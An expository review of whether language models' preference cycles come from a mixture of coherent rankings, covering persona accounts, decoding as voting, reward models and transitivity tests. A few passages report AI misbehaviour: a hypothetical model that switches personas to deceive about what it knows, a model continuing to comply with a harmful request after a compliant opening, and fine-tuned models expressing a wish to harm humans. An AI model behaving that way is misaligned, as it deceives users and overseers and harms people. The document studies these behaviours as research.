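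Even the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices can give a false picture of that person. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake has one ranking, by size, and one rule. But if each choice must be the top option in some ranking, explaining the guest's choices among N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is six for 50 slices. With N candidates on a left-right line, a voter who always picks the median one needs more than N − 6√N rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter may be better described as balancing two opposed rankings every time. So finding that six rankings fit a person's choices does not show that the person has six parts.

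### What an explanation must add

Committing to a combining rule in advance is only a partial remedy. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a complete theory of how a person's several selves reach decisions typically has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves. A theory that allows more selves can accommodate more inconsistency. Limiting the number of selves without fixing the rule isn't enough either, as the jokes and their reversed list show.

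Fixing both makes a large difference. There are 2^1,225 possible sets of answers to the 1,225 pairs in a 50-item set, but only (50!)³ ways to give three voters a ranking each. Majority voting among three coherent voters can therefore produce fewer than one in 10^175 of the possible sets. By the same count, five voters can't produce them all either. But on a single triple, three voters can produce all eight sets of answers, so a lone cycle can't refute a three-voter explanation. Allowing for random error would loosen these limits, but a full set of comparisons would still test the explanation much more severely than a striking example does.

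A majority cycle also requires voters with particular rankings. Feld and Grofman note in *Partial single peakedness* that if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then at least one voter must hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, because any two majorities share a voter. If gpt-oss-20b's answers about the runaway car are a majority vote among personas, then some persona must consider the athlete most expendable, followed by the executive and then the old woman. Other personas must hold the rankings executive, old woman, athlete and old woman, athlete, executive. A researcher could ask the personas one at a time, and if any of the three rankings is missing, the explanation is wrong.

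The researcher also has to justify the choice of parts, because grouping the same judgements differently can change the result. In Nurmi's example, three advisers compare two applicants for a university chair on three kinds of merit.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
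| Majority on each merit | A | B | B | |

A wins by two to one if the advisers are the voters, but B wins by the same margin if the merits are. Picking whichever grouping matches the final decision therefore doesn't explain that decision.

May's explanation does well by these standards. He fixed the three rankings before any student chose, and majority rule makes predictions about choices he did not test. Under majority rule, it matters which partner is richer but not by how much. If C were only a dollar richer than A, a student who followed majority rule would still choose C, because C would still be both richer and better looking. A student who used a weighted sum might well switch to A, because so small a difference in wealth would no longer matter. An experimenter could vary the gap and see which students switched.

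Researchers who study language models usually can't specify the rankings in advance. Chawla and colleagues infer them from the model's answers, which again risks fitting voters to the choices they are meant to explain. To guard against this, they withhold some of the data and test whether several rankings predict it better than one does. Extra rankings that only captured accidents in the original answers would not improve predictions of new ones. A mixture of rankings often predicted better, but for some models and tasks the method settled on a single ranking, so it doesn't treat every set of answers as a vote among several.

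This comparison still leaves out important rival explanations. Chawla and colleagues' baseline is one ranking with random error, which under their assumptions can't produce a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next with probability above one half. They note that the literature also attributes intransitivity to comparisons along several dimensions and to correlated errors. Both can occur in a single chooser. An explanation based on several coherent parts needs to predict new choices better than either of these, and better than a single noisy ranking.

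## What in a language model could be the voters, and what the voting rule?

A voting explanation of preference cycles needs voters that a researcher can identify without looking at the cycles. In language models, personas are the best-developed candidates, because several researchers have described how training on human text could lead a model to simulate them. The voting rule depends partly on how the software turns the model's probabilities into an answer and partly on how developers combined people's judgements during training.

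### From many authors to one Assistant

A chatbot's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how documents written by a great many people continue. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats each author as a draw from a population, with beliefs and desires that shape the text. To predict well, the model has to infer from the start of a document what its author believes and wants. It begins with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and the text so far narrows down the possible authors.

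In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed viewing such a model as a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compared a chatbot's character to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A person playing this game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without picking one, as long as each answer fits its earlier answers. Similarly, many characters are possible when a conversation begins, and what the chatbot writes rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the model contains an explicit representation of each character.

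*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, builds on this work. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate real people, fictional characters and even fictional AI systems. In one example, a model continues a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue it well, the model has to keep track of what both people want.

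Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, making the Assistant's good answers more likely and its bad ones less likely. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one character's traits, beliefs and preferences. A training example works like evidence about the Assistant's character, strengthening the hypotheses that predicted the answer and weakening the others.

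This would explain some odd experimental results. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm humans, and models trained to use archaic names for birds have said that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues argue that, in each case, someone who does the first thing is more likely to do the second. Newer evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which reports that models trained on stories took on the behaviour of the characters who most resembled an AI assistant.

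The insecure-code result is weaker support for the persona account than it looks. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the account would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly. The bird names are stronger support, since few people today would use them.

The persona account, taken at face value, implies that a finished chatbot has only one voter. If post-training produced a single Assistant with a coherent ranking, and the model simulated it faithfully, there would be no other rankings to combine with it and so no cycle. A vote is possible only if some uncertainty remains about which character is answering. For example, a question might fit both a cautious Assistant and a blunt one, and the two might rank the options differently.

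One model can produce characters with different preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, both as the default Assistant and under prompts that assigned it other personas. The preferences of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. But Gilg and colleagues fitted one utility score per task to each persona's choices, and such scores can't represent a cycle. Their method therefore assumes that each persona's preferences are coherent rather than testing whether they are. It also doesn't show whether several personas influence an answer when no prompt asks for any of them.

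### How complete is the persona account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour its Assistant persona explains, and describe a range of possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and only the characters it simulates have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, the model itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona answers.

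A router could create a preference cycle from two coherent personas by choosing which one answers based on the question. Marks and colleagues give an example in which switching personas produces deception rather than a cycle. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice in general and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. The chatbot's answer would then be deceptive, even though neither character lied.

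Evidence also suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave heads and tails about even odds across 50 variants of the message.

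One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to the other characters the model simulates. If so, post-training would make the voters more alike and majority cycles less likely. Another is that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view would suggest. If a single hidden agent were playing all the personas, we might expect them to share a preference. Gilg and colleagues looked for one and found no clear sign of it.

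Anthropic's *The persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make future models less like characters, because models learn to simulate personas in pretraining. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that this made their account worse at predicting behaviour.

### Choice probability as a weighted sum

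The persona account can be turned into a formula for choice probabilities. Give each persona i a weight wᵢ, the probability that it is the one answering a particular question. Let pᵢ be the probability that this persona picks A over B. Then

P(A over B) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model answering a question about gambles gives a thrifty pensioner persona a weight of 0.7 and a professional gambler persona a weight of 0.3. If the pensioner picks the safer gamble 90 per cent of the time and the gambler picks it 20 per cent of the time, the model picks it with probability 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

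*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version of this formula, which integrates over possible states of a persona instead of summing over separate characters. They call it a functional decomposition and note that the two factors need not correspond to separate modules in the model. The formula describes behaviour, and nobody has established that a language model computes its answers this way.

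For one pair of options, the formula can fit any choice probability. A probability of 0.69 could also come from one persona that always picks the safer gamble, with a weight of 0.69, and another that never does. The formula is informative only when the same personas have to account for the answers to several questions.

How informative the mixture account is depends on whether the weights are fixed. In a fixed mixture, each coherent ranking keeps its weight across all questions, while in a prompt-dependent mixture the weights change with the question or its wording. The persona account suggests that the weights depend on the prompt, because the model uses the prompt to infer who is speaking. But they might barely change between "A or B?" and "B or C?" if the wording is otherwise identical and the options are three jokes of the same kind. They might change a lot if one of the options mentions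 a religion or a political party.

The left-hand side of the formula is easier to measure than the right. Researchers can estimate it by repeating a question or by reading the model's probability for each answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the two methods on OLMo-7B, repeating each question 100 times, and found that their results agreed closely. On the right-hand side, the weights are hidden, and so are the personas' own choice probabilities unless a researcher prompts each persona separately.

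A model might also blend personas instead of choosing among them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that a chatbot's overall character is a combination of "persona vectors", which are patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as malice or flattery. A model that was 60 per cent cautious and 40 per cent blunt would then show the same mixture every time, rather than acting as a cautious character six times out of ten. Blending is closer to the weighted sum of utilities, which can't produce a cycle unless the weights change from question to question.

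### Decoding as a voting rule

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step called decoding uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The consequences for voting below are calculations from the weighted sum, not findings from Marks, Zhang or their colleagues.

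Suppose the reply is a single token naming one option, and each persona always picks the same option from a given pair, so every pᵢ is 0 or 1. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total weight of the personas that rank A above B. Greedy decoding picks A exactly when this total exceeds one half, which makes it a weighted majority vote. Sampling picks A with probability equal to the total, which is equivalent to drawing one persona at random according to the weights and letting it decide.

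If three equally weighted personas hold the hiring committee's rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two-thirds each. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so it gives the same cycle every time. As with the earlier random draw, three separately sampled answers form a cycle one time in three, and answers from a single persona never do.

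Many systems offer settings between these two, controlled by a number called the temperature. At temperature T, the software raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T before sampling. The odds here are 2 to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 4 to 1.

| Temperature | Probability of each choice around the cycle | Chance that three separate answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 100% |
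| 0.5 | 0.80 | 52% |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 27% |

The personas and their weights are the same in every row, so a researcher who reports how often a model cycles without giving the temperature has left out part of the voting rule.

The weights matter as much as the temperature. With these three rankings, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 minus the weight of the persona that ranks them BCA, and the other two choices work the same way. Greedy decoding therefore produces the cycle only if every persona has less than half the weight. If post-training gives the Assistant more than half, the answers follow its ranking. Sampling can still produce a cycle when one persona has more than half the weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, three separately sampled answers form a cycle 17 per cent of the time, less often than coin flips would.

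Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of voters holding each of the six possible rankings of three options, and found that about 6 per cent of the combinations produced a cycle. They had human raters in mind, but the same calculation applies to firm personas under greedy decoding.

If personas don't always make the same choice, greedy decoding is no longer a weighted majority vote. It picks the option with the highest weighted average probability, so a more consistent persona can prevail over one with more weight. Suppose a persona with a weight of 0.4 always picks A, and one with a weight of 0.6 picks B 60% of the time and A otherwise. The probability of A is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so greedy decoding picks A even though the persona with more weight leans towards B.

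Longer answers change the rule again. Suppose personas with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a researcher asks the model to explain its choice before giving it. If each persona would start its explanation with a different word, greedy decoding picks the first word of the persona with weight 0.4. The rest of the answer has to fit that opening, so the same persona is likely to finish it. All three answers would then follow that persona's ranking, ABC. If the model answered with a single token instead, the same weights would produce a cycle.

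### Why earlier answers can shift the weights

A model can keep one persona throughout a conversation without choosing it at the start, just as it can play 20 questions without first choosing an object. Suppose the three personas begin with equal weights and the model's first sampled answer is A over B. The persona with the ranking BCA would not have given this answer, so its weight falls to zero and the other two rise to one half each. If the next answer is B over C, only ABC is left, and the model must then pick A over C. If the next answer is C over B, only CAB is left, and the model must pick C over A. Neither sequence of answers forms a cycle.

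The example assumes firm personas and a model that draws the right conclusion from its own answers. In practice the weights on the personas are likely to change gradually. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in another role and measured how surprising each token was to the same model acting as the Assistant. The surprise was high at first and fell only as the text gave more evidence of the role. A short answer such as "A" gives very little evidence, so it may leave the weights almost unchanged.

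Marks and colleagues note that if someone writes a compliant opening for the Assistant, such as an offer to help with a harmful request, the model often goes on to comply because that is the consistent way to continue. But when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said this was incorrect and then, in the same reply, that it was correct. Their best guess is that the model had conflicting evidence about a single Assistant character, who was knowledgeable but also tended to answer "no" to simple questions of this kind. They compare this to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. If they are right, a single persona can be incoherent, and some of a model's contradictions may come from one such persona rather than from several coherent ones.

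Researchers who start a new conversation for every pair of options remove the process that would make a mixture of personas settle on one ranking. A model could therefore show a preference cycle in such an experiment and still answer any one user consistently.

### Training as an earlier vote

Pretraining may also act as a vote among the authors whose text the model is trained on. It rewards accurate probabilities, so if two-thirds of the authors who compare A with B prefer A, the best prediction is A with probability two-thirds. Different authors may compare each pair of options, so the model's choice probabilities could form a cycle even if every author's preferences are coherent.

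Post-training often combines people's judgements more directly. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a rater prefers y to z equal to

exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, z)].

Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

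Liu and colleagues proved that, if no pair is tied, a set of scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. As with utility functions, this is because preferences without a cycle form a coherent ranking, which can be turned into scores.

If the raters have a majority cycle, the reward model's scores can't represent it. With the hiring committee as raters, each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third of those with the other. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these results are all equal, so the reward doesn't favour any of the three responses. If the margins are uneven, the scores may put one response ahead, but they will still tie at least one pair or rank it against the majority's preference.

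The standard method can go against the majority even without a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses in the order ABC, and three other raters rank them CAB. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A has the best average position, so it gets the highest score, and a language model trained to fully maximize that score would always produce A. In this respect, fitting a reward model is closer to the committee's points system than to majority voting.

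A language model trained on such a reward can still have cyclic preferences, because the scores depend on the prompt. "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different prompts, each with only two responses. The same reward model can score "A" above "B" for the first, "B" above "C" for the second and "C" above "A" for the third. If those are the majority's answers, a language model trained hard enough on the reward will give all three, and its forced choices will cycle. Liu and colleagues' theorem rules out a cycle only in the scores of several responses to one prompt, such as three jokes written in reply to the same request.

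Some developers have tried to avoid the restriction to a single score. In Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback, two language models compete to produce the response that raters would prefer. Liu and colleagues show that if three responses form a majority cycle, the best strategy is to produce each some of the time. If the margins are equal, each should appear a third of the time. A model trained this way would give varied answers that reflect the raters' disagreement, and a researcher could easily mistake that variety for a set of personas.

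The voters behind a majority cycle might therefore be human raters whose judgements developers combined months before anyone asked the model a question. In that case, prompting the model's personas one at a time might reveal none of the three rankings the cycle requires. That result would show that the personas weren't the voters, but the cycle could still have come from combining the raters' judgements.

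## What pattern of choices would a mixture of coherent rankings leave?

A fixed mixture of coherent rankings can produce a preference cycle, but only a weak one. The probabilities of picking A over B, B over C, and C over A can add up to no more than 2, so they can't all exceed two-thirds. A fixed mixture can therefore explain a model that makes each of these choices with probability 0.6, but not one that makes each with probability 0.9, however many rankings the mixture contains. Psychologists use this limit to test people's choices, and the same test works for language models.

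### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of her three days and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Each building gives her a coherent ranking by distance, and the three rankings match the hiring committee's. Overall, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle leads the student to doubt her rationality.

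The student was relying on weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

This condition is natural for a chooser who applies one ranking with occasional errors. Song and colleagues note that it holds exactly when some utility function ranks A at least as high as B whenever the chooser picks A at least half the time. The adviser violates the condition even though every choice she makes follows a coherent ranking.

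Strong stochastic transitivity has the same two conditions but requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models, always meets this requirement because its choice probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

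Weak stochastic transitivity treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. A researcher testing for a mixture also has to use the size of the probabilities.

### The triangle inequality

The table lists all six rankings of three options and marks with a 1 each choice around the cycle that a ranking supports.

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
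| BCA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No ranking has a total of 3, because it would then be a cycle, and none has a total of 0, because that would be the reverse cycle. In a fixed mixture, the probability of choosing A over B is the combined weight of the rankings with a 1 in that column. Adding up the three choice probabilities therefore gives the weighted average of the totals on the right, which must lie between 1 and 2:

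1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The upper limit often appears in papers as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because P(C over A) is 1 minus P(A over C).

The sum equals 1 plus the combined weight of ABC, BCA and CAB. The adviser's probabilities add up to 2, so those three rankings must account for all her choices. The same is true of the earlier example, in which a model chose A over B in 14 of 20 answers, B over C in 13, and C over A in 13. The only mixture that matches those shares exactly is 35 per cent ABC, 30 per cent BCA and 35 per cent CAB.

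### The linear ordering polytope

With three options, the three choice probabilities, one for each pair, are the coordinates of a point in a cube. A chooser who always follows one ranking is represented by a corner. Six of the eight corners represent rankings, and the other two represent cycles. A mixture's point is the weighted average of its rankings' corners, so the possible mixtures form a solid with those six corners.

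Mathematicians call this solid the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). For any number of options, it contains every set of choice probabilities that a fixed mixture can produce. With three options, the triangle inequality cuts a pyramid off each of the two cyclic corners, leaving two-thirds of the cube's volume. Weak stochastic transitivity instead removes a smaller cube from each of these corners, leaving three-quarters.

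For up to five options, some fixed mixture fits all the choice probabilities if every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Five options have ten triples and so 20 inequalities. Only about 5 per cent of the possible sets of probabilities satisfy all 20, which makes this a stricter test than weak stochastic transitivity, which about 12 per cent satisfy.

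With six options, every triple can satisfy the triangle inequality even though no fixed mixture of rankings fits the choices. Suppose a model always picks X over B and C, Y over A and C, and Z over A and B, and chooses at random from every other pair. Every triple then satisfies the inequality. But X must be above B and Y above A in every ranking in the mixture, so a ranking that also put A above X and B above Y would contain a cycle. For the same reason, a ranking can include at most one of "A over X", "B over Y" and "C over Z". The probabilities of these three choices can therefore add up to at most 1 in a fixed mixture, but here each is 0.5, so they add up to 1.5.

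The full list of conditions grows quickly, to 910 for six options and 87,472 for seven. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) knew of no complete list for eight options, but reported that it has at least 488,602,996 entries. Their paper, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, avoids the list by representing each ranking as a path through a network. For the 50 jokes that Chawla and colleagues used, there are 39,200 triangle inequalities. Satisfying all of them is necessary for a fixed mixture but not sufficient to establish one.

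### Weak cycles, strong cycles and hidden conflicts

The two conditions can disagree in either direction.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Fails | Fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Fails | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Holds | Impossible |

One mixture that produces the 0.6 cycle gives a weight of 4/15 to each of ABC, BCA and CAB, and 1/15 to each of their reversals (CBA, ACB and BAC). The rankings that put A above B are ABC, CAB and ACB, and their weights add up to 9/15, or 0.6. The weights for B above C and for C above A also add up to 0.6.

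The 0.9 cycle would require ABC, BCA and CAB to have a combined weight of 1.7, which is impossible because the weights can't total more than 1. A mixture could fit if it also included the cycle as one of the chooser's possible states, but the cycle would need at least 70 per cent of the weight. A single chooser who changes criterion from pair to pair and slips 10 per cent of the time would explain the same numbers more simply.

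In the last row, the chooser picks A over C 60 per cent of the time, so the majority choices follow the ranking ABC and weak stochastic transitivity holds. But any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so a fixed mixture of such rankings could never choose C over A. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use a similar example and a 0.6 cycle to show that weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply that choices fit a fixed mixture of rankings, or the reverse.

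Conflicts of this kind are easy to miss. In an example from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, a student considers moving to a second adviser, who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. No fixed mixture of rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more consistent than the first adviser's. At most 10 per cent of the rankings could put B above A, and at most 10 per cent could put C above B, so at least 80 per cent would have to put A above C.

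Choices that fit a fixed mixture could still come from a single noisy ranking. With up to five options, a fixed mixture can reproduce any choice probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, including those from a Bradley–Terry model. A majority cycle that satisfies the triangle inequality is better evidence of several rankings. With three options, only a sixth (by volume) of the choice probabilities that produce a majority cycle satisfy the inequality.

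### From counts to a verdict

Researchers usually estimate choice probabilities from a limited number of answers. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the range from one-half to two-thirds is only 17 points wide. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Wasson and colleagues avoid sampling error by reading the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

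If the observed shares lie inside the polytope, a fixed mixture fits them perfectly and no further test is needed. If they lie outside, the researcher finds the point in the polytope that makes the observed counts most likely and then calculates how often sampling error alone would produce a fit at least as poor. That point lies on the polytope's surface, where the standard chi-squared test is inaccurate, so Regenwetter and colleagues use a weighted combination of several chi-squared distributions.

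Song and colleagues compare the fixed mixture with an alternative that allows any choice probabilities. They use Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence. The alternative allows every set of probabilities that a mixture can produce, which limits how strongly the data can favour the mixture. If the alternative treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely, the factor in favour of the mixture can reach about 20 with five options but only 1.5 with three. Choices among just three options can therefore be strong evidence against a fixed mixture but never substantial evidence for one.

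### What the test can miss

The software that picks a model's answers can hide a mixture. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one-half into a certainty, so a model with a 0.6 cycle would appear to have three probabilities of 1 and fail the test. Even a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.6 to 0.69 and the sum to 2.08, which also fails. High temperatures have the opposite effect. Above about 3.2, the probabilities in the 0.9 cycle fall below two-thirds and the cycle passes. A researcher therefore needs the model's original probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

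A prompt-dependent mixture can also fail the test even if all its rankings are coherent. Suppose ABC, BCA and CAB usually have equal weights. Only BCA ranks B above A, so if its weight drops from one-third to one-tenth when the question is "A or B?", the model picks A with probability 0.9. With similar shifts on the other two questions, the model also picks B over C and C over A with probability 0.9, which completes the cycle.

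Moving some weight from one ranking to another changes a choice probability by at most the amount moved. In the 0.9 cycle, the three probabilities sum to 2.7, which is 0.7 above the limit of 2. The shifts away from any common starting point must therefore average at least 23 per cent of the weight per question.

Passing the test doesn't show which rankings the model uses. A model that follows ABC half the time and CBA half the time has a choice probability of one-half for every pair, as does a model that uses all six rankings equally or one that chooses by flipping a fair coin. The 0.6 cycle could come from the mixture of six rankings above or from a mixture of four, with 40 per cent on ABC and 20 per cent each on BCA, CAB and CBA.

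But the probabilities restrict which mixtures are possible. In every mixture that produces the 0.6 cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB have a combined weight of 80 per cent, and each has at least 20 per cent. For example, rankings with A above B have 60 per cent of the weight, and so do rankings with B above C. The two groups must therefore overlap by at least 20 per cent, and ABC is the only ranking in both. Someone looking for the personas behind such a cycle would then know roughly how often each of the three rankings should appear.

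Choices can look like a mixture of coherent rankings even when none of the parts is coherent. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, Birnbaum imagines someone who answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. The answers form a cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. The three choice probabilities are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, which is within the limit of 2, so the choices pass the test although the answers in every round are incoherent. Birnbaum recommends analysing each round's answers together. Experiments that use a fresh conversation for each question can't do this because they have no such rounds.

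### The precedent in human choices

Some of the gambles that Song and colleagues gave the Llama models come from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), where Tversky designed them to produce cycles. He showed each prize as a number but each chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. He expected some people to switch from choosing by prize to choosing by chance of winning as the gap between two gambles widened.

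After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky selected eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. One student later described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Six of the eight students made choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky found five of the violations statistically significant. But he used the standard chi-squared test, and Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one violation remained significant when Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with a suitable distribution.

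Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the triangle inequality. The first student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70 per cent of the time, the $4.50 one over the $4.00 one 60 per cent of the time, and the $4.00 one over the $5.00 one 85 per cent of the time. These shares add up to 2.15, but with only 20 choices per pair, sampling error could easily explain the excess over 2 (p = 0.34). The third student's shares added up to 2.35 on one triple, and only this student's choices clearly failed to fit a fixed mixture (p = 0.01). Another case was borderline (p = 0.05).

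Regenwetter and colleagues add that Tversky picked these eight students because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, so one clear violation among 18 volunteers might be chance. Tversky had argued that preselection had no bearing on whether a given person reliably violates transitivity. He has a point, since he selected the students using separate data. But if all eight students' choices fit a mixture, at least one would still reach p = 0.01 by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

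To avoid the selection problem, Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, only two fell significantly outside the polytope, both from the same student. According to the 2010 companion paper, 34 of the 54 satisfied both the triangle inequalities and weak stochastic transitivity without allowing for sampling error. Three sets significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity but were still compatible with a fixed mixture of coherent rankings. However, about three such violations would be expected by chance in 54 sets.

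The experiment also shows that counting cycles is a poor test of whether choices fit a mixture. A mixture that draws a new ranking for every question produces some cycles even when all its rankings are coherent. In one set, one student's choices formed 49 cycles out of 200 triples of answers and still fitted a fixed mixture perfectly. One of the two significant violations came from a set of the same size with only 29 cycles.

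Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the power of their test by simulating 1,000 choosers whose probabilities lay at random points outside the polytope. The test correctly rejected a mixture for 76.6 per cent of them. It would detect a small excess, such as a true sum of 2.15, less often. When they reanalysed an experiment on gray jays, the test rejected a fixed mixture for four of the 12 birds.

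They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences in people. But *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes violations of transitivity as regularly documented, and Butler and Pogrebna found frequent cycles with lotteries they had designed to produce them. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but he doubts that a person's repeated choices are independent, as the test assumes. Independence is easier to achieve with a language model, because a new conversation doesn't include the earlier answers.

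## Do language models' choices show that pattern?

In the strictest test so far, Wasson and colleagues examined 60 sets of moral choices by five language models and did not find this pattern. A fixed mixture of coherent rankings fitted 13 of the sets, and none of those had a majority cycle. But Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than one does. The two teams measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

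### Two earlier studies with few cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of large models are coherent enough for one utility function to describe them. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips.

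In the utility function, each outcome has an average utility and its own amount of random variation, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. This description predicted choices more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones.

Finding so few cycles is good evidence that the choices follow an order, but it doesn't rule out several rankings behind them. If one ranking has more than half the weight, the majority choices follow it and never cycle, whatever the other rankings look like. Many of the pairs were also easy, such as saving a child from terminal illness versus owning a parrot, and a model doesn't need a stable view of everything to choose between those.

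Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers from both presentation orders before looking for cycles, because they had noticed that models sometimes pick the same label whichever option it stands for. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered the sum to $1,000. They conclude that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and that averaging correctly turns such answers into a tie. Averaging also made the answers fit a utility function better.

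Song and colleagues also found few violations, though in models that have long since been replaced. They had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 make 60,000 choices between gambles. They tested both weak stochastic transitivity and the fixed mixture for every combination of model, gamble set and question format, for a total of 600 tests. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten of them against the fixed mixture. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to converse and follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format that wrote prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

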